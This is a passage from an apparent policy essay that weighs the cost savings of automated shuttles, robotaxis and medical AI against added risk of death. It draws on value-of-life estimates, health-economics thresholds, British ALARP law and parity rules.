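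Wages show no such gap. When American workers changed jobs, those who moved into more danger gained about as much pay per unit of risk as those who moved into less danger gave up. The estimates implied a VSL of about $8 million in 2001 dollars, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But these workers chose to move, and someone who wanted three times the going rate for extra danger would have stayed in her old job. The data therefore show what people accept when they are free to refuse, which a passenger may not be if the city automates every bus.

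The wage evidence also weakens the case for a multiplier because the $14.2 million may already be close to willingness to accept, although official guidance describes it as willingness to pay. The figure comes from wage studies, and extra pay for dangerous work is money that people accept for bearing a risk. If so, tripling it would count the difference between the two measures twice. Some British researchers have instead combined the two measures. Wolff describes a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay to avoid a road injury from which they would fully recover, and what compensation they would need after suffering it, then combine the two sums into one value for the injury. They then ask what risk of death would be as bad as the injury, and use the answer to calculate a value for preventing a death.

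For an American analysis, a ratio of one is therefore the better main estimate, and a ratio of three belongs in a sensitivity test. The shuttle causes two extra deaths per 10 million hours, so the choice of ratio changes the result only if the shuttle saves between $2.84 and $8.52 an hour. The automated system costs $15 an hour, so the driver would have to cost between about $18 and $23.50. If the driver costs less than that, the shuttle's extra risk outweighs its saving at either ratio.

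### Cheaper and slightly worse medicine

Health economists have argued about the same trade-off for more than twenty years. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and compare the cost of each QALY with a threshold such as $50,000. A health service normally uses the threshold to decide how much to pay for a better treatment. In *New and Dis-Improved*, Kent, Fendrick and Langa (2004) considered treatments that are worse but cheaper. They introduced the term "decremental cost-effectiveness" for treatments that save enough money to make up for the health they lose, and proposed "acceptability trials" to test whether the loss is small enough.

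Researchers have found very few such treatments. Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Much cheaper, almost as good*, searched the medical literature from 2002 to 2007 and found 2,128 comparisons in 887 publications. Only nine, covering eight innovations, saved at least $100,000 for each QALY lost. One innovation was opening several blocked heart arteries from inside the vessel instead of performing bypass surgery. Others included watching a groin hernia instead of operating, and cleaning and reusing the filters in dialysis machines. The savings ranged from $122 to almost $12,000 per patient, and the losses ranged from about eight hours to one week of healthy life.

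The result doesn't establish that good trade-offs of this kind are rare, because companies seldom set out to develop a slightly worse treatment and researchers seldom test one. AI could change that, because software that gives medical advice may cost a small fraction of what a clinician's time costs. But patients lost little health in the cases that passed the review, whereas an AI system that occasionally misses a fatal illness could easily shorten its patients' lives by more than a week on average.

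O'Brien and colleagues argue that the threshold may need a kink, with a higher value for health lost than for health gained. If people demand more to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain, a health service that pays up to $50,000 to gain a QALY should perhaps insist on saving more than $50,000 before it gives one up. They call the first amount the "buying price" of a QALY and the second the "selling price". If the selling price were twice the buying price, it would be $100,000, the cut-off that Nelson and colleagues used.

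In *Caveat emptor NICE*, Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015) reject pricing health losses above health gains. NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, requires a new treatment to be clinically effective before it considers whether the treatment is good value, so it never assesses the value of a cheaper but slightly worse one. Dowie and colleagues think this harms patients, and one of their examples fits an AI system well. Suppose an AI system that advises patients saves £60 per patient but loses each of them an average of 0.002 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or about 18 hours of healthy life. Over 1,000 patients, it saves £60,000 and loses two QALYs. If the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the £60,000 gains other patients three QALYs, and overall health rises by one QALY.

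With a kink that doubled the selling price of a QALY to £40,000, the NHS would have to refuse. It would protect two QALYs for one group of patients but give up the three that the £60,000 could buy for other patients. Dowie and colleagues cite an estimate that gaining a QALY in the NHS actually costs about £13,000. At that price the £60,000 would buy 4.6 QALYs, so the kink would do even more harm.

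A cheaper option can fail a cost-benefit test even if health losses are valued no higher than health gains. Dowie and colleagues cite a Belgian calculation that switching patients from one cholesterol drug to a cheaper one would save €131 per patient but lose 0.03 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). That saves less than €5,000 for each QALY lost, which is too little to buy back the lost health.

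Some critics say that patients have a right to the care they already receive. Dowie and colleagues reply that present patients could keep the old treatment, while people who fall ill later would lose nothing they had been receiving. They also argue that someone choosing a rule without knowing which illnesses she or her family will get would want the health service to spend its money where it does the most good. The same reply applies to the shuttle, since someone who moves to the city next year has never ridden with a human driver. It is weaker for residents who already depend on the buses and can't keep the old ones running for themselves.

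A better argument for a kink relies on the health service's other options for saving money, not on how people feel about loss. The service could also save £60,000 by cutting its least cost-effective programme. If that programme spends £100,000 per QALY, the cut would lose only 0.6 QALYs, while the AI system would lose two. The AI system would then have to save at least £100,000 per QALY lost to be the best way to save money. Dowie and colleagues might answer that health services can't reliably find and close their least cost-effective programmes. That is often true, but it is a reason to look harder for them before accepting worse care.

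### Where the savings go

The argument for a single threshold depends on the saving going back into health care. Critics point out that nobody can guarantee this, even in a public system. Dowie and colleagues reply that nobody knows exactly which services lose money when the NHS buys an expensive new drug, so it would be unfair to demand more certainty about where the savings from a cheap treatment go. This is a good reply for a health service with a fixed budget, because other departments can spend whatever one department saves.

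A private clinic that saves £60,000 can give the money to its owners, hire a specialist, or cut its fees so that some people who could not afford a consultation get one. Which it does depends on how much competition it faces and who pays the bills. If the money simply becomes somebody's income, it offsets little of the harm to health. By Broughel and Viscusi's estimate of how income affects mortality, the savings from a system that just breaks even would prevent only about one death for every ten the system causes.

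The saving is still worth £60,000 to whoever gets it, so the deployment may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a defender of the private clinic can no longer argue that patients as a group end up healthier, and has to argue that money for some people justifies worse health for others, which is harder to accept. A public hospital that buys the same AI system could still argue that patients as a group benefit if it commits the savings in advance to specific health uses, such as shortening waits for surgery.

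### Involuntary and dreaded risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring similar benefits. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing with those of hazards that people don't choose, and estimated an activity's benefits by how much money people spent on it or earned from it. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that his method assumes society has already settled on about the right balance of risk and benefit for familiar technologies.

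That assumption is doubtful, because people may put up with a danger only because they can't change it. Starr's figure also makes no sense as a multiplier on the VSL, because a death would then count as a $14.2 billion loss. The savings from an AI system that saved $15 an hour would justify at most one extra death per 950 million hours, a year's work for more than 470,000 people.

A multiplier for involuntary risk would also have to apply to both sides of the comparison. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb didn't choose the risk from the bus, whether a person or a machine is driving it. If the city counts involuntary deaths double, it must do so for those caused by human drivers as well as those caused by the machine. The multiplier then gives more weight to any difference in safety, whichever driver is safer. It would count against machines in particular only if automation moved risk from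 people who chose it to people who didn't, for example by protecting passengers and endangering cyclists.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, commissioned research on whether deaths that people dread should have a higher value. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, report an experiment with 78 people in four cities. Each participant had to accept a small increase in one of two risks of death, such as 10 in 50 million, and said which she would prefer. She then said how large that increase would have to become before she switched to the other risk. If she was indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in a fire and an extra 20 in 50 million chance of dying in a car, she valued avoiding the fire twice as highly:

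*M*(fire) / *M*(car) = extra car risk / extra fire risk = 20 / 10 = 2

Here *M* is the rate at which she would trade money for a lower risk of that kind of death.

The researchers first asked their questions with the causes of death identified only by letters, then repeated them with the causes named. The difference between the answers measured dread. People clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places, and had little or no special dread of being hit by a car. But they also gave less weight to causes that were very unlikely to kill them, and for the dreaded causes the two effects roughly cancelled out. Chilton and colleagues concluded that one value should apply to all the causes they studied.

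The same logic might apply to robotaxis while they are rare. If machines come to do most of the driving, they will no longer be an unlikely cause of death, and dread may have more effect on what people would pay to reduce the risk.

A second study in the same report asked people, as citizens, to set priorities for the country. They gave more weight to younger victims, to deaths after long suffering and to victims who were not to blame. They put rail passengers well ahead of car drivers when the researchers described the drivers as responsible for their own deaths. The researchers predicted from the results that the preference for rail passengers would shrink to 1.16 to 1 if the car users were not to blame.

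Blame could matter because automation may change who dies. Suppose robotaxis prevent the deaths of some drunk drivers but kill a few sober passengers and pedestrians. Many citizens would think the sober victims deserved more weight. Even so, a 16 percent premium is very small beside the multiples of three and 1,000. With buses, automation may hardly change the share of victims who are to blame, because passengers and pedestrians usually don't cause the crash.

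More recent international evidence supports using a single value across types of risk. In the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a statistical review of VSL research, income was the only factor whose effect was strong enough to justify an adjustment. Values for transport risks did not differ reliably from those for risks at work. Studies of cancer produced values about $1.6 million to $2.1 million higher, but the OECD did not recommend a cancer premium because cancers vary so much. An analyst could still test a premium for a scan-reading system that misses tumours. Adding $2 million to a VSL of $14.2 million raises the estimated cost of the harm by 14 percent, which is much less than the uncertainty about how many tumours the system misses.

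### How safe people want machines to be

People demand much more safety when researchers ask directly about machines. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Each participant rated how acceptable various yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, would be for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. The researchers then worked out the death rate that a given share of people would accept for each kind of vehicle. In both countries, people wanted self-driving vehicles to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

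It would be a mistake to take the answers literally, because people may call a risk unacceptable in a survey but still take it every day to get to work. Half the Koreans would accept a yearly death rate of 1 in 100,000 from human driving, but the real rate was more than eight times as high. In China the real rate was about 90 times what half the participants would accept. A regulator who enforced these answers would have to ban ordinary cars.

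In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 percent would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer. Much of the resistance seems to come from people's opinions of their own driving. The typical participant thought 66 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as she did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars. Participants asked about a human ride-hailing driver were somewhat less strict, which suggests a separate dislike of machines, but the difference was clear only at high levels of safety.

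This survey can't show how much extra risk people would accept for a lower fare, because its scale started at "as safe as the average driver" and nobody could choose a cheaper ride that was slightly more dangerous. A newer British survey did include a less safe option, although it compared the vehicle with a competent and careful driver, who is presumably safer than average. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that the share of people willing to use the vehicle rose steeply with its safety.

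| Safety compared with a competent, careful driver | Share willing to use the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

DG Cities also reports a February 2025 survey on whether people would support the widespread introduction of automated vehicles in Britain. Support was almost twice as high if the vehicles were expected to cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent as it was if they were expected to leave them unchanged. People may therefore support automated vehicles that make the country's roads modestly safer, even if they want a much larger improvement before riding in one themselves.

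Other worries may make people reluctant to ride in driverless cars. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports a national survey in which more than six in ten people expected not to ride in them. About 85 percent thought widespread use of the cars would eliminate jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. If expected job losses are part of why people won't ride, an analyst who uses their refusal to set a higher price for deaths will count the drivers' losses twice.

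Most of this research is also one-sided. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) points out that researchers have often asked people how dangerous they think automated vehicles are, but seldom how dangerous they find the human drivers around them.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Shariff and colleagues attribute the public's safety demands to psychological biases. Most drivers can't be much safer than average, so people who believe that two-thirds of crashes would be eliminated if everyone drove like them are usually wrong. When Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's opinions of their own driving would make those people less demanding, they found the biases very hard to overcome.

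Dowie and colleagues also think public policy should correct some common attitudes. They note that people feel more for one person who gains a year of healthy life than for 30,000 people who each lose a day. A health service that followed this feeling would give up 30,000 days of healthy life, or about 82 years, to gain one year.

On the other side, cost-benefit analysis gets its authority from using the values of the people affected. If analysts discard every attitude they consider irrational, the result reflects their own values instead. Fear is also unpleasant even when it is unjustified. A passenger who spends half an hour each morning expecting the shuttle to crash is worse off than one who spends it reading, even if the shuttle is perfectly safe. And some people want a person to answer for a death, a preference that doesn't depend on any factual mistake.

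Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by putting each attitude in the right part of the calculation. Where people have false beliefs about their own driving, analysts should rely on crash records, which are better evidence. Distrust needs different treatment. Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the car because they trusted it less, not because they feared it more. Some may not have believed the safety figure. That doubt is reasonable for a system with a short record, but it concerns *h*, the number of extra deaths. The analyst has already allowed for it in estimating *h* and should not raise *V* for the same reason.

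The analysis should count fear during the ride as a cost to passengers. The city could measure it by discounting fares on a few automated routes while human drivers still serve the same stops. If passengers need 30 cents off the fare to choose the automated bus, that 30 cents covers both their fear and the risk as they see it, so the city should not also count the full VSL for the passengers' share of the risk. The discount needed may shrink as people get used to the buses. The desire to have someone answer for a death is harder to price, and a law that makes the company pay for the harm it causes would satisfy it more directly than a multiplier on the VSL.

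Analysts must also predict what people who dislike the machine will do. If fear drives passengers from the automated shuttle, which killed six people, back to their scooters, which killed nine, more people will die. The analysis of the shuttle should count those extra deaths even if the analyst considers the fear irrational.

### What a higher price costs in lives

A multiplier can apply only to the extra deaths a machine causes or to all the deaths it causes, and the effects are very different. With a multiplier of three, the table compares the harm per hour from two automated shuttles with that from drivers who kill four people per 10 million hours.

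| | Standard value | Extra deaths count triple | All machine-caused deaths count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle that kills six | $2.84 | $8.52 | $19.88 |
| Shuttle that kills two | –$2.84 | –$2.84 | $2.84 |

In the last column, the shuttle that kills two counts as killing six, so the analysis treats it as more dangerous than the drivers. If the shuttle saved only $1 an hour, the city would reject it even though it is cheaper and safer, and two more people would die in every 10 million hours than if the city had used it.

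A demand that machines be four or five times as safe as people works the same way. If a machine saves no money, counting each death it causes *k* times means it passes the cost-benefit test only if it is at least *k* times as safe. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Suppose automated cars were half as deadly as average drivers and could replace a tenth of all driving. They would prevent about 1,800 deaths a year, but a rule requiring them to be four times as safe would keep them off the road.

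Waymo may already be safe enough to satisfy many people. For injuries, Korean respondents in the survey wanted self-driving vehicles to be 4.0 times as safe as human-driven ones, and Chinese respondents wanted 2.4 times. Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own benchmark, which makes it 5.6 times as safe, enough to meet both standards. By the stricter insurance institute benchmark, the reduction is 55 percent, which makes it only 2.2 times as safe, just short of the Chinese standard. If the law required such multiples, whether Waymo could operate might depend on how many human crashes are assumed to go unreported, even though it reduces injuries by either benchmark.

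Pricing extra risk above the standard value saves lives when a machine is less safe than the people it replaces, at a financial cost a city might reasonably accept, but the same caution can lead to more deaths when the machine is safer. A city that wants to account for the public's dislike of losing safety can avoid this by applying the multiplier only to extra deaths.

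## Rules that forbid trading safety for savings

Counting each extra death three times makes a less safe machine harder to justify, but a large enough saving still outweighs the harm. A parity rule instead forbids any replacement that is less safe than what it replaces, however much money it saves. Under a strict parity rule, the city could not use a shuttle system that killed five people where its drivers killed four, even if the company provided it for free.

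British safety law falls between this position and the cost-benefit test. It takes cost into account but gives safety more weight, and regulators are much more willing to accept cost as a reason for not adding a precaution than as a reason for removing one.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually speak of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Both phrases take their meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Under that decision, an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

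In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution fails as soon as it costs more than it is worth. Gross disproportion demands more spending than that. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the views of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the test as a formula. An employer may leave out a precaution if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The courts have never set a value for the factor. HSE has no formula for it, but its inspectors use rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, traces these numbers to John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested them at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

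Suppose the city had to apply this test to its shuttles. Keeping the drivers prevents two deaths per 10 million hours, which is worth $2.84 an hour at $14.2 million a death. The cost of keeping them is what the city would save by switching to the $15 system.

| Disproportion factor | The city must keep its drivers unless they cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary cost-benefit test) | $17.84 an hour |
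| 2 | $20.68 |
| 3 | $23.52 |
| 10 | $43.40 |

The city could replace a $25 driver at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 10. In this example, a factor of 3 has the same effect as tripling the value assigned to each extra death.

The factor rises with the danger people already face. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, it starts at 1, because a lower factor would imply "a bias against safety", and has a suggested maximum of 10. Above certain limits of risk, companies have to act almost regardless of cost. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) gives the suggested limits as a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The limit is looser for workers because they benefit directly from the activity.

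These factors multiply a lower value than American analysts use. HSE's guidance for chemical sites put the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A factor of two raises that to £3.3 million, still well below the American $14.2 million even after allowing for inflation. So for low risks to the public, the British duty may require less spending on safety than the American cost-benefit test, which applies no such factor.

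The duty can also push employers towards automation. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazards, HSE expects companies to adopt safer new technology unless they can "unequivocally" demonstrate gross disproportion. If an automated shuttle killed two people where the drivers killed four, the city would have to switch under a factor of 3, even if the machine cost $8 an hour more than the drivers.

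### Reverse ALARP

Suppose a gas detector fails on an oil platform that will close in two years. The operator calculates that a new detector would cost 20 times the value of the risk reduction it would provide before the closure, and decides not to replace the old one. Safety engineers call this "reverse ALARP", meaning using a cost-benefit argument to justify lowering the existing standard of safety.

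Oil & Gas UK's guidance rejects the argument. Companies must meet established good practice before they start weighing costs, and since the operator installed the detector in the first place, replacing it must be good practice. The operator may leave it out only if the original reason for it no longer applies, for instance because the platform no longer handles gas.

HSE took the same position in its note on major hazards, which said that the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option" and that HSE would let companies relax their controls only in exceptional cases. Its examples were new evidence that a chemical is far less toxic than previously thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Both involve a reduced danger, so neither covers a safety measure that has only become expensive compared with a new substitute, as happens with cheap AI.

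HSE has since withdrawn the note, so it is no longer current policy. In June 2025 HSE announced a review of its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, though it did not intend to change the principles in its framework for judging which risks are tolerable. HSE's page on cost-benefit analysis still bars companies from using it "to undermine existing standards and good practice". ONR's guide is more specific and sets something close to a parity rule for nuclear sites. A company should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is "demonstrably equivalent or better", and ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides.

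But this is a regulator's policy, not a statute. ONR says that good practice has no legal basis of its own. A company may choose another approach if it can show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and a court would make the final decision.

The argument from good practice is also weaker than it looks. ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. A company may have installed the detector because it was unusually careful. If companies can never remove extra precautions, careful ones have a reason not to try them.

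Under this rule, the answer also depends on what a city already uses. ONR wants companies choosing between designs to begin with the safest option and settle on the safest one that is reasonably practicable. A city starting a shuttle service under that approach would consider human drivers first. At a factor of 3, it could reject drivers who cost $25 an hour and buy the automated system. A neighbouring city that already employed drivers at $25 an hour would be lowering an existing standard if it switched, and a regulator could refuse, even though the buses and the risks to passengers would be the same as in the first city.

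A driver who brakes for a child is preventing a death, whatever the city hired her for. One could object that she is there to do the work and was never a safety measure like a gas detector, but it makes more sense to ask how removing her changes the risk than to argue about whether she counts as a safety measure.

### Is gross disproportion justified?

In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum*, a judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. The Act requires what is reasonably practicable, and the courts added the word "gross". In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the criticism. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* attributes much of the cost and delay in British nuclear projects to risk aversion, and Burges Salmon quotes its proposal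 to ask instead what is "proportionate", given the level of risk.

The UK government chose a milder change. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers by the end of the year, while keeping the present level of protection. (The paper states the existing test backwards, giving it as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.) The wider programme is running late. In *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reports that an assessment from late September found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, with some definitions of risk more than 90 days overdue.

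In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve the "apparent conflict" between the duty and cost-benefit analysis. The two can agree if the factor corrects for something the benefit estimate leaves out.

Uncertainty is the best candidate for justifying such a factor. HSE warns in its note on major hazards that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true frequency is equally likely to be ten times the engineers' estimate or a tenth of it, the expected frequency is about five times the estimate. A factor of 5 would then be ordinary cost-benefit analysis that accounts for this uncertainty.

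Uncertainty explains only part of the practice. HSE asked for "cautious best estimates" of risk and then applied the factor, which counts some of the uncertainty twice. Uncertainty also doesn't explain why the factor should be higher for people already in more danger. That looks like a judgment about fairness, which a single value of a statistical life cannot reflect. Jones-Lee and Aven (2017), in *Weighing private preferences in public sector safety decisions*, accept that values based on people's preferences should be only one input to a decision, alongside expert analysis and informed judgment.

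The ban on reverse ALARP is harder to reconcile with cost-benefit analysis. If the factor allows for uncertainty, it should shrink towards 1 as evidence accumulates, and a large enough saving should eventually justify removing a well-understood precaution. People may demand more money to give up safety than they would pay to gain it, but that supports putting a higher price on the loss rather than banning the trade.

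### Parity tests that bear on AI

Several laws and official guidelines set a parity test for machines. The table gives the central wording of five: the US power to exempt vehicles from safety standards, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the rules that a German government ethics commission proposed for automated driving in 2017, the US aircraft certification regulation, and the usual US route for clearing medical devices.

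| Rule | Test | Can a saving offset lower safety? |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle exemptions | "an overall safety level at least equal to" that of vehicles without an exemption | Not under this test, but other grounds are looser |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | No |
| German ethics commission (advisory) | "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" | No |
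| US aircraft certification | Unmet requirements need "factors that provide an equivalent level of safety" | No |
| US medical-device clearance | "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device" | No |

The American vehicle law shows that legislators can choose a weaker rule. A small manufacturer can seek an exemption if compliance would cause "substantial economic hardship", and a low-emission vehicle can qualify if the exemption "would not unreasonably lower the safety level". Congress was therefore willing to give up a little safety for cleaner air or a struggling company's survival, provided the exemption was in the public interest, but it created no similar exemption for cheaper labour.

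Two of these parity tests do little to limit the replacement of people, because they compare products with other products rather than with human workers. The American exemption compares one vehicle with another, so it matters to a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or the mirrors. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car that meets every standard needs no exemption, and the test never compares its software with a human driver. In medical-device clearance, a new scan reader has to match a device already on the market, which may be an older scan reader. A hospital can then use the new one to do work that radiologists used to do.

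Under American law, regulators must weigh a riskier medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. This trade-off includes only health effects, so the money a hospital saves does not count.

The British Act compares the machine with a careful and competent human driver, whose crash rate nobody has measured. Its second aim is that roads in Great Britain should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. A robotaxi could meet the driver standard and still fail this one if low fares put enough extra traffic on the roads. Ministers must write safety principles guided by both aims, and officials use those principles to judge each vehicle, so the ministers' wording will determine how strict the standard is in practice.

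Aviation provides the closest precedent for replacing a worker. Airlines and manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot should rest during the cruise while the other flies alone with more help from automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep and having no colleague to catch mistakes. The burden of proof was on those who wanted the change, so the agency could decide against it without finding that it was more dangerous.

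### What strict parity costs

A parity rule would forbid a driving system that is 1 percent more deadly than the average driver, even if it saved $1 a mile. American roads have 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the system would add 0.011 deaths over that distance. At $14.2 million a death, the added deaths would cost about a sixth of a cent per mile. Counting injuries and damage as well brings the harm to about half a cent per mile.

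Giving up $1 a mile to avoid so small a risk costs $9.1 billion per death prevented. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* estimates that every $108.5 million of cost leads to one death by making people poorer, so $9.1 billion would lead to 84. That estimate is shaky, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, at $1.085 billion, the rule would cause about eight deaths for each one it prevented.

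A sensible company would try to offset the added risk by paying for safety elsewhere. If safer crossings can prevent a death for $14.2 million, spending a sixth of a cent per mile on them would cancel the extra deaths and leave over 99 cents of the saving. A regulator could allow this by applying parity to the robotaxis and crossings together. The crossings might not protect the same people the robotaxis endanger, but a total ban protects nobody any better unless the company responds by improving its cars.

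A strict parity rule does much less damage where labour is cheap. The shuttle with two extra deaths per 10 million hours causes $2.84 of harm an hour. If it saves $10 an hour, a parity rule costs the city $7.16 an hour in lost net benefit. If it saves $3, the rule costs 16 cents. If it saves $1, the shuttle fails the cost-benefit test too, and the parity rule gives the right answer without requiring an estimate of the value of a death. A parity rule therefore costs a city little when it replaces badly paid workers, but it may cost a hospital a great deal when it replaces a $250-an-hour specialist.

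### The case for a crude rule

Companies that sell AI systems have reasons to underestimate their risks. Suppose sellers typically report half the true number of deaths, the city doesn't know this, and the shuttle saves $3 an hour. The shuttle can pass the cost-benefit test with up to about six reported deaths per 10 million hours. At that limit, the true number is about 12 and the net loss is $8.70 an hour. Under a parity rule, the seller can report no more than four deaths, so the true number is at most eight and the net loss at most $2.70 an hour.

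Parity limits the damage from biased estimates but doesn't remove it. A city that knows the size of the bias can do better by correcting the figures, but usually it won't know. A parity rule also leaves fewer numbers to argue about, because the seller gains nothing by exaggerating the saving or choosing a low value for a death. British regulators evidently worry about skewed figures. ONR warns its inspectors to check that companies have not inflated the cost of a precaution, and HSE wants sensitivity tests particularly when a company uses cost-benefit analysis to argue against a precaution.

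Another defence of parity is that it protects people who never agreed to the risk. A passenger can accept a slightly more dangerous ride for a lower fare, but the cyclist beside the bus gets no discount, and the company has no practical way to ask her. Under parity, automation should not make her worse off, at least if the AI must be as safe as human drivers for cyclists as well as on average. Some philosophers would say she has a right to that protection. A cost-benefit analyst could answer that cyclists also pay taxes and use public services, so they may share in the city's saving. That answer is weaker when a private company keeps the money.

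A parity rule can also make systems safer by keeping them off the market until they improve. A company allowed to sell the unsupervised shuttle might never offer the $1-an-hour remote supervisor who prevents its excess deaths. A parity rule would require the company to offer the supervisor, which would raise the city's net benefit as well as its safety.

Once a company has matched human drivers, however, a parity rule gives it no further reason to prevent the next death, even if it could do so for a few dollars. The British duty is better in this respect because an employer has to keep looking for further precautions and adopt each one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Parity can also delay improvements that depend on experience with real passengers, although a small trial would avoid much of that problem.

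Ease of enforcement is the weakest of the usual defences of a parity rule. Regulators do not have to estimate the value of a death or what a driver would earn elsewhere, but they still have to compare two rates of rare events. With the usual 5 percent standard of proof, a system exactly as safe as human drivers would fail to demonstrate parity 95 percent of the time, however long the trial, so in practice a system has to be clearly safer than people to pass. If regulators relax that standard, they accept some chance of extra deaths and need a way to decide how large a chance is tolerable.

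### On average or for every group?

Suppose the city's drivers kill three passengers and one cyclist in every 10 million hours, and an automated system would kill one passenger and two cyclists. The system passes a parity test on average, since total deaths fall from four to three, but fails a test that protects every group, since cyclists' deaths double. Rejecting it to protect cyclists would result in one more death overall in every 10 million hours.

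The city may not have to choose between drivers and automation. Suppose passenger deaths are spread evenly across the network, but all the cyclists' deaths happen on busy routes that make up a fifth of the service. If the city keeps drivers on those routes and automates the rest, 1.4 passengers and one cyclist die. The total of 2.4 deaths is lower than with all drivers or all automation, and no group is worse off. Applying a rule to each group separately gives the city a reason to look for this arrangement, which an average would have hidden.

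*Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) describes a rule of this kind from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets. Automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no less safe than human drivers in any set of conditions their makers approve them for, such as city streets, freeways or driving at night. A company could not offset a bad record on freeways with an excellent one on quiet streets.

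The second half of this rule is much easier to defend than the first. When a system is worse than people in one setting, the regulator can close that setting and leave the rest open, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Requiring vehicles to be ten times as safe as people on average would keep out vehicles that save many lives. In Waymo's own comparison, its vehicles are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers for all injury crashes and about 20 times as safe for serious ones, so whether they passed would depend on which injuries the regulator counted.

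Conner argues that human drivers set far too low a standard, and the British limits give him some support. Road crashes killed about 1 in 9,300 Americans in 2025, slightly more than the 1 in 10,000 a year that British guidance suggests as the highest risk an industrial site should impose on any member of the public. That death rate is a good reason to make roads safer by every means available, including robotaxis that are only twice as safe as human drivers.

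A rule that requires safety in each driving condition can also fail to protect some groups of people. A vehicle could be safer than human drivers at night overall and still be worse at seeing pedestrians in dark clothes. But if a regulator divides the population into enough groups, almost any system will look worse for at least one of them, often by chance. If a system is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and the test for each group has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group will appear to be in more danger.

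HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites offers a workable compromise. A site's controls were good enough only if any relatively high risk to a group or individual was as low as reasonably practicable. Applied to AI, that would allow a system to be somewhat worse for one group if it was better overall, but only after its owner had taken every precaution to protect that group, except those with grossly disproportionate costs. The limits on individual risk would still apply. The scan-reading system that gives 200 patients with a rare condition an extra 1 in 100 chance of dying exceeds the British limit for the public a hundredfold, and no improvement for other patients would excuse it. If the hospital can identify those patients in advance, it could send their scans to a radiologist.

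## Who gains and who is harmed

A limit on individual risk protects people from the worst dangers, but a deployment within that limit can still put all the harm on some people and give all the savings to others.

Suppose a national company automates its shuttles. Its drivers work 100 million hours a year, about 50,000 full-time jobs, and their vehicles kill 40 people. The automated shuttles kill 90, and all 50 extra victims are pedestrians. The company saves $1.15 billion a year in wages after paying for the system. The dismissed drivers lose $150 million of that, or $3,000 each, so society saves $1 billion. (These figures are invented, though the drivers' loss is close to what studies of low-paid workers suggest.)

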